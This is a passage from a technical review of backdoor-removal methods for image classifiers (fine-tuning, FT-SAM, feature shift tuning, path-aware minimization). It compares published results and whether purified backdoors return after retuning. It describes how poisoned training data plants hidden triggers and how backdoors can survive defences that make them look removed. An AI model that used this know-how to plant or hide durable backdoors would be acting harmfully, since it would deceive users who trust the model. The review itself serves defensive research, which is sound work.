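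Shrinking weights that feed directly into batch normalization raises the measured curvature along them, so a network with smaller norms can appear sharper. Reducing norms is therefore different from reducing λmax, although FT-SAM's objective is meant to do both.

The distance the weights move has the best direct support as an explanation for backdoor removal. Wei and colleagues removed backdoors by deliberately increasing this distance, and also by continuing along the path of vanilla fine-tuning. The long SGD run on the last layer also supports this explanation. FT-SAM may work partly because its step toward higher loss produces larger gradients, which move the weights farther at the same learning rate.

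But the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. In Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's experiment, random noise damaged clean accuracy before it removed the backdoor. D3 trains on clean images throughout, which steers the network towards weights that still classify them correctly. Distance, like sharpness, also depends on which weights one counts and how one scales them.

One could separate these explanations by running vanilla fine-tuning at several learning rates until the weights moved as far from their starting point as they do under FT-SAM. If the two methods then removed the backdoor equally well, distance would explain FT-SAM's advantage. If FT-SAM still did better, the next step would be to compare the curvature and norms of the resulting networks. None of the three groups reports such a matched comparison.

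### Backdoors that are already in flat regions

In Wei and colleagues' tests, backdoors trained into flat regions survived several fine-tuning defences, including FT-SAM. A flat loss landscape is therefore not evidence that a network is clean. Searching for flatness also does little to move the optimizer away from a backdoored solution that is already flat.

Sharpness could still affect how easily a defender can remove a backdoor. By the formula above, raising the poisoned loss by 2 requires moving the weights a distance of 0.2 if the curvature is 100, but a distance of 2 if the curvature is 1. Flatter backdoors should then survive defences that move the weights only a short way, but not those that move them farther. D3's results fit this prediction, since it kept the ASR below 3% for every flat-region backdoor in the same tests.

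## Why published fine-tuning results disagree

Papers report very different results for vanilla fine-tuning, even when they test the same attack on the same dataset. The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Other causes include the poisoning rate, the attacker's training settings, the clean data and how much loss of clean accuracy researchers accept.

### Four results for the same attack

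*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reports that vanilla fine-tuning removed the Blended attack from CIFAR-10 models at a 10% poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues left most of the backdoor in place at the same rate. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), a study of backdoor-removal benchmarks, repeated the benchmark's version with eight random seeds, and at least seven of the models kept an attack success rate above 5%.

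| Paper | ASR after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning rate | Clean images | Network | Initial rate in original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 97.8% | 0.001 or 0.0001 | 50,000 | PreAct-ResNet18 | Same as fine-tuning |
| Zhu and colleagues | 82.22% | 0.01 | 2,500 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.01 |
| Xu and colleagues | Above 5% in at least 7 of 8 models | 0.01 | 2,500 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.01 |
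| Min and colleagues | Low (plotted without exact figures) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs in the first three rows. Min and colleagues used 100 epochs for their other baselines on CIFAR-10, and probably for this one.

Sha and colleagues had by far the most clean data but the lowest learning rate, and they removed the least of the backdoor. Min and colleagues succeeded with the fewest images. They tried learning rates up to three times as high as Zhu and colleagues did, and they set their clean images aside before training the backdoored model, so the network had not fitted them. Their Hello Kitty picture also had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

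The network design matters too. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their test on VGG19-BN, fine-tuning left an ASR of 56.21%. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two other networks at a learning rate of 0.01 after a Blended attack. This left an ASR of 52.07% for ResNet-20, a small network, and 9.73% for VGG-16. Because these experiments differ in several settings, we cannot tell how much each one contributed.

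### Doubling the learning rate

Pham and colleagues also provide a much cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 models for 50 epochs at two learning rates, using 5% of each dataset as clean data. The poisoning rate was 10%, and every model in the table started with an ASR above 99%. ImageNet-10 contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy before | ASR at 0.005 | Clean accuracy at 0.005 | ASR at 0.01 | Clean accuracy at 0.01 |
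|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.62% | 93.31% | 97.30% | 3.09% | 97.21% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 96.71% | 52.74% | 97.19% | 1.86% | 96.46% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.54% | 14.08% | 90.17% | 1.79% | 88.68% |
| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 89.65% | 6.71% | 73.27% | 10.47% | 51.38% |
| ImageNet-10, Blended | 89.12% | 2.91% | 72.35% | 6.88% | 59.00% |

On GTSRB, fine-tuning fails against BadNets at a learning rate of 0.005 but works at 0.01, so two researchers who each tried only one of these rates would reach opposite conclusions about the defense. The fine-tuned models differ by less than 0.1 percentage points in clean accuracy, so a defender who measured only that could hardly tell that one still contains the backdoor.

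On ImageNet-10, both learning rates badly damaged the network. The ASR was higher at the higher learning rate, probably because a network that misclassifies half its inputs assigns some triggered images to the target class by mistake. Random guessing among ten classes would give an ASR of about 10%.

Xu and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in fourteen ResNet-18 models with a BadNets backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate. The average ASR after fine-tuning was 85.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61.3% at 0.02 and 1.8% at 0.05. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 5% or less in no models at 0.01, one at 0.02 and all fourteen at 0.05.

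They report that the drop in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy broadly followed the sum of the learning rates over the run. This supports the explanation based on how far the weights move, but the fit is not exact. The sweep appears to have used ten epochs of fine-tuning. Eight models fine-tuned for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 still had an average ASR of 36.9%, although the product of rate and epochs was twice as large as for ten epochs at 0.05. Perhaps the clean images stopped producing useful gradients, or a high rate itself helps by adding noise or instability.

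### Backdoors from a few poisoned images

Min and colleagues make the main case that the learning rate alone does not explain the disagreement. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, then fine-tuned them at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, looking for settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%. Fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but mostly failed at 5% and below. At 1%, the BadNets attack success rate was still 99.83% after fine-tuning. Higher learning rates helped slightly against Blended but reduced clean accuracy too much.

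A backdoor is harder to remove when fewer training images are poisoned. To explain this for the Blended attack, Min and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the features that the network passes to its last layer. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed their own cluster, separate from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed.

Suppose the last layer computes a score for "airplane" by adding two features, each with a weight of 1, and a real airplane has features (1, 0). If a triggered frog has features (0, 1), setting the second weight to zero removes the backdoor without changing the airplane's score. But if the triggered frog also has features (1, 0), any last layer will give it the same score as the airplane, so removing the backdoor while still classifying airplanes correctly requires changing the earlier layers.

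The results of training only the last layer fit this account. At high poisoning rates, it reduced the ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but at 1% and 0.5% it removed none of the backdoors. Min and colleagues used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for this test, which may also have mattered. When Karim and colleagues trained only the last layer with SGD, they needed 2,500 epochs to remove most of the Blended backdoor.

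However, separate features do not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. Triggered images also formed their own cluster in Zhu and colleagues' Blended model, which kept most of its backdoor. The learning rate or another setting must still determine whether the network uses that separation.

### Forcing the features to shift

Min and colleagues then tested whether changing the features would remove these backdoors. They replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network. Averaged over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, this reduced the ASR from 89.94% to 15.11%, while vanilla fine-tuning reduced it to 74.36%. When they let the random last layer train too, the average ASR was 52.60%.

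These results support the account, but a random last layer also creates a large loss on clean images. As with fine-pruning, part of the benefit could come from the larger gradients this loss produces.

Their full method, feature shift tuning, also starts with a random last layer and trains the whole network, but it adds a penalty for returning to the old last layer:

minimize L_c + α u·u₀, with ‖u‖ = ‖u₀‖

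Here L_c is the clean loss, u contains the new last-layer weights and u₀ the original ones. If u₀ = (3, 4), the product u·u₀ is 25 when u is also (3, 4), zero when u is (4, −3) and −25 when u is (−3, −4). The penalty turns the last layer away from its old direction, so the earlier layers have to produce different features for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. Fixing the length of u prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the weights very large.

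The table compares vanilla fine-tuning with feature shift tuning, which used α = 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01 and ten epochs.

| Attack and poisoning rate | ASR before | Vanilla fine-tuning | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 99.83% | 0.01% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 99.07% | 0.02% |
| Blended, 1% | 98.12% | 82.36% | 0.19% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46% | 75.99% | 0.06% |
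| SSBA, 1% | 79.54% | 30.16% | 0.56% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20% | 12.69% | 0.04% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.16% | 94.83% | 0.30% |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 99.96% | 1.71% |

Across a larger set of 19 CIFAR-10 models, feature shift tuning left an average ASR of 0.52% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.06% to 93.07%. It was less effective on VGG19-BN, which has several linear layers at the end. Even after Min and colleagues extended the penalty to all of those layers, the average ASR was 6.18%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.53% to 87.15%.

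Feature shift tuning succeeded at a learning rate where vanilla fine-tuning failed, so the objective clearly matters and the learning rate alone doesn't explain the difference. But the method's penalty also moves the last layer away from its starting weights, much as Wei and colleagues' D3 does, so distance from those weights could still be part of the explanation.

Min and colleagues tested learning rates only up to 0.03, so their experiment also does not show what a higher rate would do. In Xu and colleagues' models, the backdoor disappeared somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05. But fine-tuning at 0.05 lowered the accuracy of matching networks without a backdoor by 4.36 percentage points, so a requirement to keep clean accuracy around 92% would probably have ruled out that rate.

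### The attacker's training settings

Other researchers have removed BadNets at low poisoning rates with vanilla fine-tuning. All the results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Paper | Poisoning rate | Initial rate in original training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 1% | 0.1 | 100% | 99.83% |
| Pham and colleagues | 1% | 0.01 | 75.11% | 2.98% |
| Xu and colleagues | 5% | 0.1 | About 97% | 36.9% |
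| Zhu and colleagues | 5% | 0.01 | 89.52% | 2.50% |
| Pham and colleagues | 5% | 0.01 | 100% | 1.74% |

The backdoors survived better in networks originally trained at a learning rate of 0.1. Large steps during that training may have led to weights that smaller steps later do not easily disturb. But the papers also differ in the amount of clean data and the design of the trigger, and the pattern does not hold for the Blended attack. Min and colleagues removed Blended from networks trained at 0.1, while Zhu and colleagues could not remove it from a network trained at 0.01.

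Xu and colleagues tested more directly how the original training affected BadNets, keeping the fine-tuning learning rate at 0.01. They also tested neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes one copy of the network and uses it to guide another.

| Original training | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs at 0.1 | 36.9% | 48% |
| 40 epochs at 0.01 | 13.2% | 44.3% |
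| 100 epochs at 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Lowering the original learning rate seems to have made the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, but it made little difference to NAD unless training also lasted longer. The last two rows each cover only three models, and the networks trained for 100 epochs started with a slightly weaker backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore do not settle on one cause.

The learning-rate schedule matters as well as the initial rate. For WaNet, Dynamic and one other attack, BackdoorBench's default settings lower the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training stops after 100 epochs, so the rate never falls. When Xu and colleagues trained BadNets models with this schedule, three methods (fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD) brought the ASR to 5% or less in only 15 of 33 runs. With the usual cosine schedule, the same methods did so in all 33.

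Settings like these can be easy to miss. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) gives an example from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The published code for an attack called A3FL sharply reduced the honest participants' learning rate just as the attack began. Rerunning the attack with a constant rate showed that the reduction strongly affected the attack's success.

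Fine-tuning can also remove backdoors planted at low poisoning rates. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) poisoned roughly 1% to 2.5% of the training images for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning for a few epochs on a separate clean set, made from 19% of the original data, removed most of the backdoors, but the NasNet architecture still had an ASR of almost 20% when the trigger was a black square.

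### Uneven tuning and accuracy budgets

Researchers often compare methods at a single learning rate, which can favour whichever method suits that rate. On GTSRB, Pham and colleagues ran FT-SAM against BadNets at a rate of 0.005 and obtained an ASR of 0.20%. This is 93 percentage points lower than vanilla fine-tuning at the same rate, but only three points lower than vanilla fine-tuning at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, vanilla fine-tuning at 0.01 had a lower ASR than FT-SAM (1.79% against 2.50%) but also lower clean accuracy (88.68% against 90.25%).

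A new method may also get more tuning than its baselines. Zhu and colleagues kept the learning rate for vanilla fine-tuning at 0.01 but adjusted FT-SAM's radius between 2 and 10 in tests at lower poisoning rates. They did tune some baselines, raising the threshold for adversarial neuron pruning from 0.2 to 0.4 because the recommended value did not remove the backdoors.

Even a well-tuned baseline can be misleading if researchers tune it with information a defender would not have. BackdoorBench chooses the threshold for adversarial neuron pruning that gives the lowest ASR on the test set, subject to a limit on lost accuracy. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean accuracy, allowing a loss of two points, pruning brought the ASR to 5% or less in only 3 of 14 models.

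Clean accuracy needs a separate control, because some of the drop after a defence has nothing to do with the backdoor. For each backdoored network, Xu and colleagues trained a matching network with almost no poisoned images, then applied the same defence to both. In the benchmark's BadNets setup, vanilla fine-tuning lowered the matching networks' clean accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and i-BAU lowered it by 5.70.

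The same control showed that some accuracy gains were not due to backdoor removal. WaNet's schedule leaves the original network undertrained, so fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the matching networks by 1.99 points. After Xu and colleagues switched WaNet to the cosine schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.78 points. The defence effectiveness rating hides this problem because it counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero loss.

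### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would test each method across a wide range of learning rates and of any setting that controls its strength, such as SAM's radius, then plot ASR against clean accuracy for every setting. One method would be clearly better only if it had a lower ASR at the same clean accuracy, across the range of clean accuracy that matters to users.

The defender also has to choose the final setting using clean data alone. Suppose the defender uses the highest learning rate that lowers clean accuracy by no more than two points. Of the two rates Pham and colleagues tested, the defender would choose 0.01 for BadNets on GTSRB, leaving an ASR of 3.09%, and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, leaving 14.08%. On ImageNet-10, the defender would reject both. A stricter or looser accuracy limit could change the ranking of methods, so the full curves are more useful than a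 single point.

The comparison should also cover several poisoning rates and original training schedules, and include repeated runs and matching backdoor-free networks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They recommend giving every method the same tuning effort, repeating each experiment and testing the defence on models without backdoors. When they ran one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but ASR varied widely for more than half.

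However, Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimated several methods. On the full ImageNet dataset, NAD and i-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy. Learning rates that were too high for the dataset may partly explain those failures, as they may for fine-tuning on ImageNet-10.

Xu and colleagues provide repeated runs, matching controls and a short sweep of learning rates, but they do not plot a full learning-rate curve for each method. For BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, such a curve would show whether vanilla fine-tuning needs a learning rate above 0.03 or cannot remove the backdoor without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

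## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

So far, a removal method has counted as successful if it brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. A low ASR directly shows only that the original trigger no longer works. The backdoor might still return after a little more training, or part of its internal mechanism might remain and other inputs could activate it.

A few triggered images can restore most backdoors that purification has removed, including those removed by FT-SAM. The evidence about other inputs is weaker, because small computed changes to an image can fool clean networks too.

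### How a backdoor can hide behind a low ASR

In the earlier example, the network's score for the attacker's class was a(c + bt), with t equal to 1 on triggered images. Clean fine-tuning weakened the trigger by lowering a from 2 to 0.5, but left b at 5.

Retraining on a triggered image can restore this backdoor faster than a clean network could learn it. A small gradient step raises the score in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, (c + b)² + a². With c = 1, the squared length is 36.25 for the purified network and 5 for a clean one with a = 2 and b = 0, so the same step raises the purified network's score about seven times as much.

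### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for this head start in purified models. Their retuning test trains a model for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all clean except for one to ten, depending on the attack, that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. More triggered images would have raised the ASR of a clean model too, and the test would no longer have distinguished purified models from clean ones.

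The experiment compared five practical methods with two controls: a clean model and a backdoored model purified with the real trigger. This purification consisted of fine-tuning on a small dataset in which 10% of the images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Average ASR before the test | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after |
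|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Purified with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| i-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF (trigger reconstruction) | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.57% | 99.97% |

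The attack success rate (ASR) after purification poorly predicted the ASR later in the test. After feature shift tuning, the average ASR was 0.7%, the same as the clean model's, but it then rose to 94%. Clean accuracy hardly changed during the test (from 92.85% to 92.89% for FT-SAM on BadNets), so a user who measured only accuracy would not notice that the backdoor had returned.

The average ASR also returned to a high level on other networks and datasets, but a few backdoors stayed mostly or entirely inactive. The ASR after the test was only 0.82% for a Blended backdoor that had been planted at a 1% poisoning rate and removed by neuron pruning. With FT-SAM as the defense, the ASR after the test was 32.16% for Blended at a 10% poisoning rate and 17.96% for the label-consistent attack on ResNet-50.

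Besides forgetting the backdoor, the control purified with the real trigger learned to give the correct label when the trigger was present, which may oppose relearning. Against the Blended attack, it resisted relearning better than the clean model did. The test therefore measures resistance to relearning, which is not quite the same as the absence of a backdoor.

### How fast a removed backdoor comes back

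Sha and colleagues instead measured relearning by retraining both purified and clean models with enough poisoned data to plant a backdoor even in the clean ones, then comparing how long each took. After fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of a BadNets model from 95.4% to 7.3%, retraining at a 10% poisoning rate brought it back to 93.5% within two epochs. A clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

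The gap also appeared at a 1% poisoning rate, where the clean model took 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 81.9% and the purified models passed that level in three to six. Almost every defence tested left the model easier to backdoor than a clean one. However, no clean model went through the same defences, so some of the speed could come from the extra training rather than from traces of the old backdoor.

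### The straight line back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity to investigate why most purified models failed the retuning test. Two networks are linearly connected if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. If W₀ is the backdoored model and W₁ the purified one, the points on that line are

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

For example, a weight that is 3 in the backdoored model and 1 in the purified one is 2 at t = 0.5. Wei and colleagues extended the same kind of line past the fine-tuned network, to t = 2. Min and colleagues went from the purified model back towards the backdoored one.

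Clean error barely rose along the line between the purified and backdoored models. The ASR had to climb from near zero at the purified end to near 100% at the backdoored end, so the useful measurement is where the climb began. For the practical methods, the ASR tended to pass 20% in the half of the line nearer the backdoored model. For the model purified with the real trigger, it stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model.

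Min and colleagues conclude that practical purification stops too close to the backdoored model along this path, so a little retraining can move the weights back. They also place the two models in separate basins of the loss landscape, but that description fits only loosely. Basins are normally separated by a barrier where the error is higher than at both ends. Here, the error on triggered images is already near its maximum at the purified end, and there is almost no barrier on clean images.

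The position t is also measured as a fraction of the line rather than as a distance. Suppose two backdoors stop working once the weights have moved a distance of 1. If one purified model is 2 away from its starting point and the other is 5 away, the switch occurs at t = 0.5 for the first and t = 0.2 for the second. An earlier switch in the model purified with the real trigger could therefore mean that the model moved farther in a similar direction, or that it moved in a direction that disables the backdoor sooner. The interpolation results alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

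### Path-aware minimization

Min and colleagues turned this finding into a defence, path-aware minimization, which tries to leave a margin between the purified model and the point where the backdoor returns. Because a defender lacks the real trigger, the method first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct something similar. It adds this to some of the defender's images, keeps their correct labels and mixes them with clean images. Starting from the backdoored weights W₀, each update of the current weights W then works as follows:

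1. Find the direction back to the backdoored model: D = W₀ − W.
2. Step a distance ρ in that direction: V = W + ρD/‖D‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at V, using a minibatch from the mixed dataset.
4. Apply that gradient to the current weights: W ← W − η∇L(V).

If W is 2 away from W₀ and ρ is 0.5, V is a quarter of the way from W back to W₀. The loss at V stays high while the reconstructed trigger still works there, so training keeps changing W until the trigger fails even after a step of 0.5 back towards W₀. SAM also computes its gradient at a shifted point, but it shifts towards higher loss rather than specifically towards the backdoored model.

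In the same ResNet-18 experiments, path-aware minimization reduced the average ASR to 2.24%, and the retuning test raised it only to 4.55%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. The method was less durable on Tiny ImageNet, where the test raised the average ASR from 1.56% to 7.48%. Purification also lowered clean accuracy more there, by almost five points.

A larger step made removal more durable. These are the results for Blended on CIFAR-10:

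| Step ρ | Clean accuracy after purification | ASR after purification | ASR after the retuning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used ρ = 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for the other two attacks. A defender who does not know the attack could not choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum, such as 92%.

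### A second group's results

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who did not develop FT-SAM, obtained less favourable results in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They ran the retuning test on ResNet-18 models with ten different backdoors. The table includes shared adversarial unlearning, which trains the network to resist small harmful changes to its input, and their own method, BI-BAU.

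| Method | Average ASR before the test | Average ASR after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Purified with the real trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Path-aware minimization | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 10.83% | 77.73% |

Path-aware minimization did worst against attacks whose triggers resemble ordinary image features, probably because BTI-DBF reconstructs those triggers poorly. Against Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, the ASR rose again to 82.50%. Even purification with the real trigger failed against Refool, and the ASR was 70.80% after the test, so knowing the trigger does not guarantee durable removal.

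The two groups also disagree about BadNets. At the same 10% poisoning rate, Min and colleagues found an ASR of 100% after retuning a pruned model and 1.47% after path-aware minimization. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse, with 3.60% and 58.10% respectively. However, Zhu and colleagues describe using only 0.02% of the training set as clean images, or ten images, while Min and colleagues used almost 1,000. Unless that figure is a misprint for 2%, the two tests are hardly comparable.

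BI-BAU trains on images with small changes meant to act like the unknown trigger, again with correct labels. It also adds a term that falls as the weights w leave their backdoored values w_b:

1 / [1 + (w_b − w)ᵀF(w_b − w)]

F is the Fisher information matrix for the altered images, so weight changes count most in the directions that most affect the model's predictions on those images. As in Karim and colleagues' method, a separate penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean images near their old values.

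In a comparison over four attacks, adversarial training alone left an average attack success rate of 65.67% after the retuning test. Adding the parts of BI-BAU aimed at the backdoor reduced this to 6.82%. Those parts include the distance term and a constraint on the altered images, and Zhu and colleagues did not separate their effects. The full method also lowered clean accuracy from 90.32% to 84.18% over the ten attacks.

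### Traces inside the network

One can also look for a remaining backdoor without retraining. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, selected the trigger neurons in each layer of a backdoored model by their trigger-activated change. They then measured how closely the activations of the same neurons in a purified model resembled the originals on triggered images. If S is this similarity, with a value of 1 for the backdoored model itself, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

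(S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

A clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. If the similarity is 0.8 for the purified model and 0.5 for the clean one, the coefficient is 0.6.

Many purified models with an ASR near zero still had high coefficients. Feature shift tuning scored especially high, perhaps because replacing the last layer disconnects the backdoor from the output but leaves much of it in place. FT-SAM and i-BAU scored lower. Zhu, Liang and Wu, two of whom also developed FT-SAM, suggest this is because both methods' objectives resemble adversarial training.

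However, a backdoor can return even when the coefficient is low. i-BAU scored low here but had the highest average ASR in Min and colleagues' retuning test. The 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues gives a clearer example, using a coefficient rescaled so that a clean model would score 0.5. For BadNets, shared adversarial unlearning scored 0.17 and neuron pruning 0.62, so the unlearned model looked much cleaner. But the retuning test raised the unlearned model's ASR to 96.90%, compared with 3.60% for the pruned model.

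### Other inputs that reach the target class

Even if the original trigger stops working, a different pattern might produce the same output. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternative triggers, which are input changes that look different from the original trigger but shift the network's internal features in a similar direction.

They tested two defences on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor. After neural attention distillation, the original triggers had ASRs of 8% to 10%, about chance level for ten classes, while the alternative triggers had ASRs of 63% to 85%. After BAN, which fine-tunes the model while perturbing its neurons, the ASRs were 9% to 21% for the original triggers and 74% to 87% for the alternatives. Alternative triggers often still worked after Abad and colleagues had trained a model to ignore the original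 one.

Abad and colleagues did not search for alternative triggers in clean models, which would have been an important control. This matters because any image classifier can be vulnerable to small changes computed to produce a chosen class. They computed each alternative trigger separately for a particular image and model, so these triggers are not fixed patterns like a white square. On several undefended models, an ordinary search that did not use the model's internal features succeeded about as often as theirs.

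Zhu, Liang and Wu's results show how much comparison with a clean model can matter. With full access to the CIFAR-10 models, they made small computed changes to triggered images and reached the target class 93.92% of the time in purified models and 85.00% in clean ones. With only query access, the rates were 59.93% in purified models and 56.98% in clean ones. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where full access gave 71.04% in purified models and 39.76% in clean ones. Purified models seem more vulnerable than clean ones, but most of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 does not require a backdoor.

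Min and colleagues report a sharper contrast between purified and clean models. Their changes to triggered images raised the attack success rate of purified models by 66 percentage points on average and rarely affected clean models. But they designed the changes not to affect the model purified with the real trigger, which stood in for a clean model, so the design accounts for part of the contrast. The result still shows that purified models have something exploitable that clean models lack.

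### Learning rate, flatness and lasting removal

None of these studies varied the purification learning rate and then ran the retuning test, so whether a higher rate removes backdoors more durably remains unmeasured. Min and colleagues did not include vanilla fine-tuning at any learning rate.

Sha and colleagues come closest, since their alternating schedule reaches a learning rate of 0.1. When they retrained purified BadNets models at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% for their method and 76.3% for anti-backdoor learning, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data. This is weak evidence for high learning rates. Anti-backdoor learning had left an ASR of 89.6% before the retraining, so its backdoor may never have gone away. A useful comparison would start from models that all had a low ASR and differed only in the learning rate used to purify them.

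In more direct tests, seeking flatter minima with SAM did not make backdoor removal last. FT-SAM's average ASR after the retuning test was 87%, slightly above the 84% for neuron pruning and below the 92% to 98% for the other three practical methods. When Min and colleagues added SAM to fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers, the average ASR after the test was 97%, compared with 92% without SAM. But they used a radius of 1 and 20 epochs for FT-SAM, while its developers used a radius of 2 and 100 epochs, so a stronger setting might do better. They also did not measure the curvature of any purified model.

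The results for path-aware minimization make distance from the backdoored weights a more promising explanation than flatness. If distance matters more, a higher learning rate could help by moving the weights farther, as long as it moves them in a useful direction. To test this, one could fine-tune copies of the same backdoored model at several rates, keep those with equally low ASRs and similar clean accuracy, and run the same retuning test on each. Measuring each copy's distance from the original weights and its largest Hessian eigenvalue would show which better predicts the backdoor's return. The experiment would also need to include clean models fine-tuned at the same rates, because a high learning rate might change how quickly any network learns a trigger.
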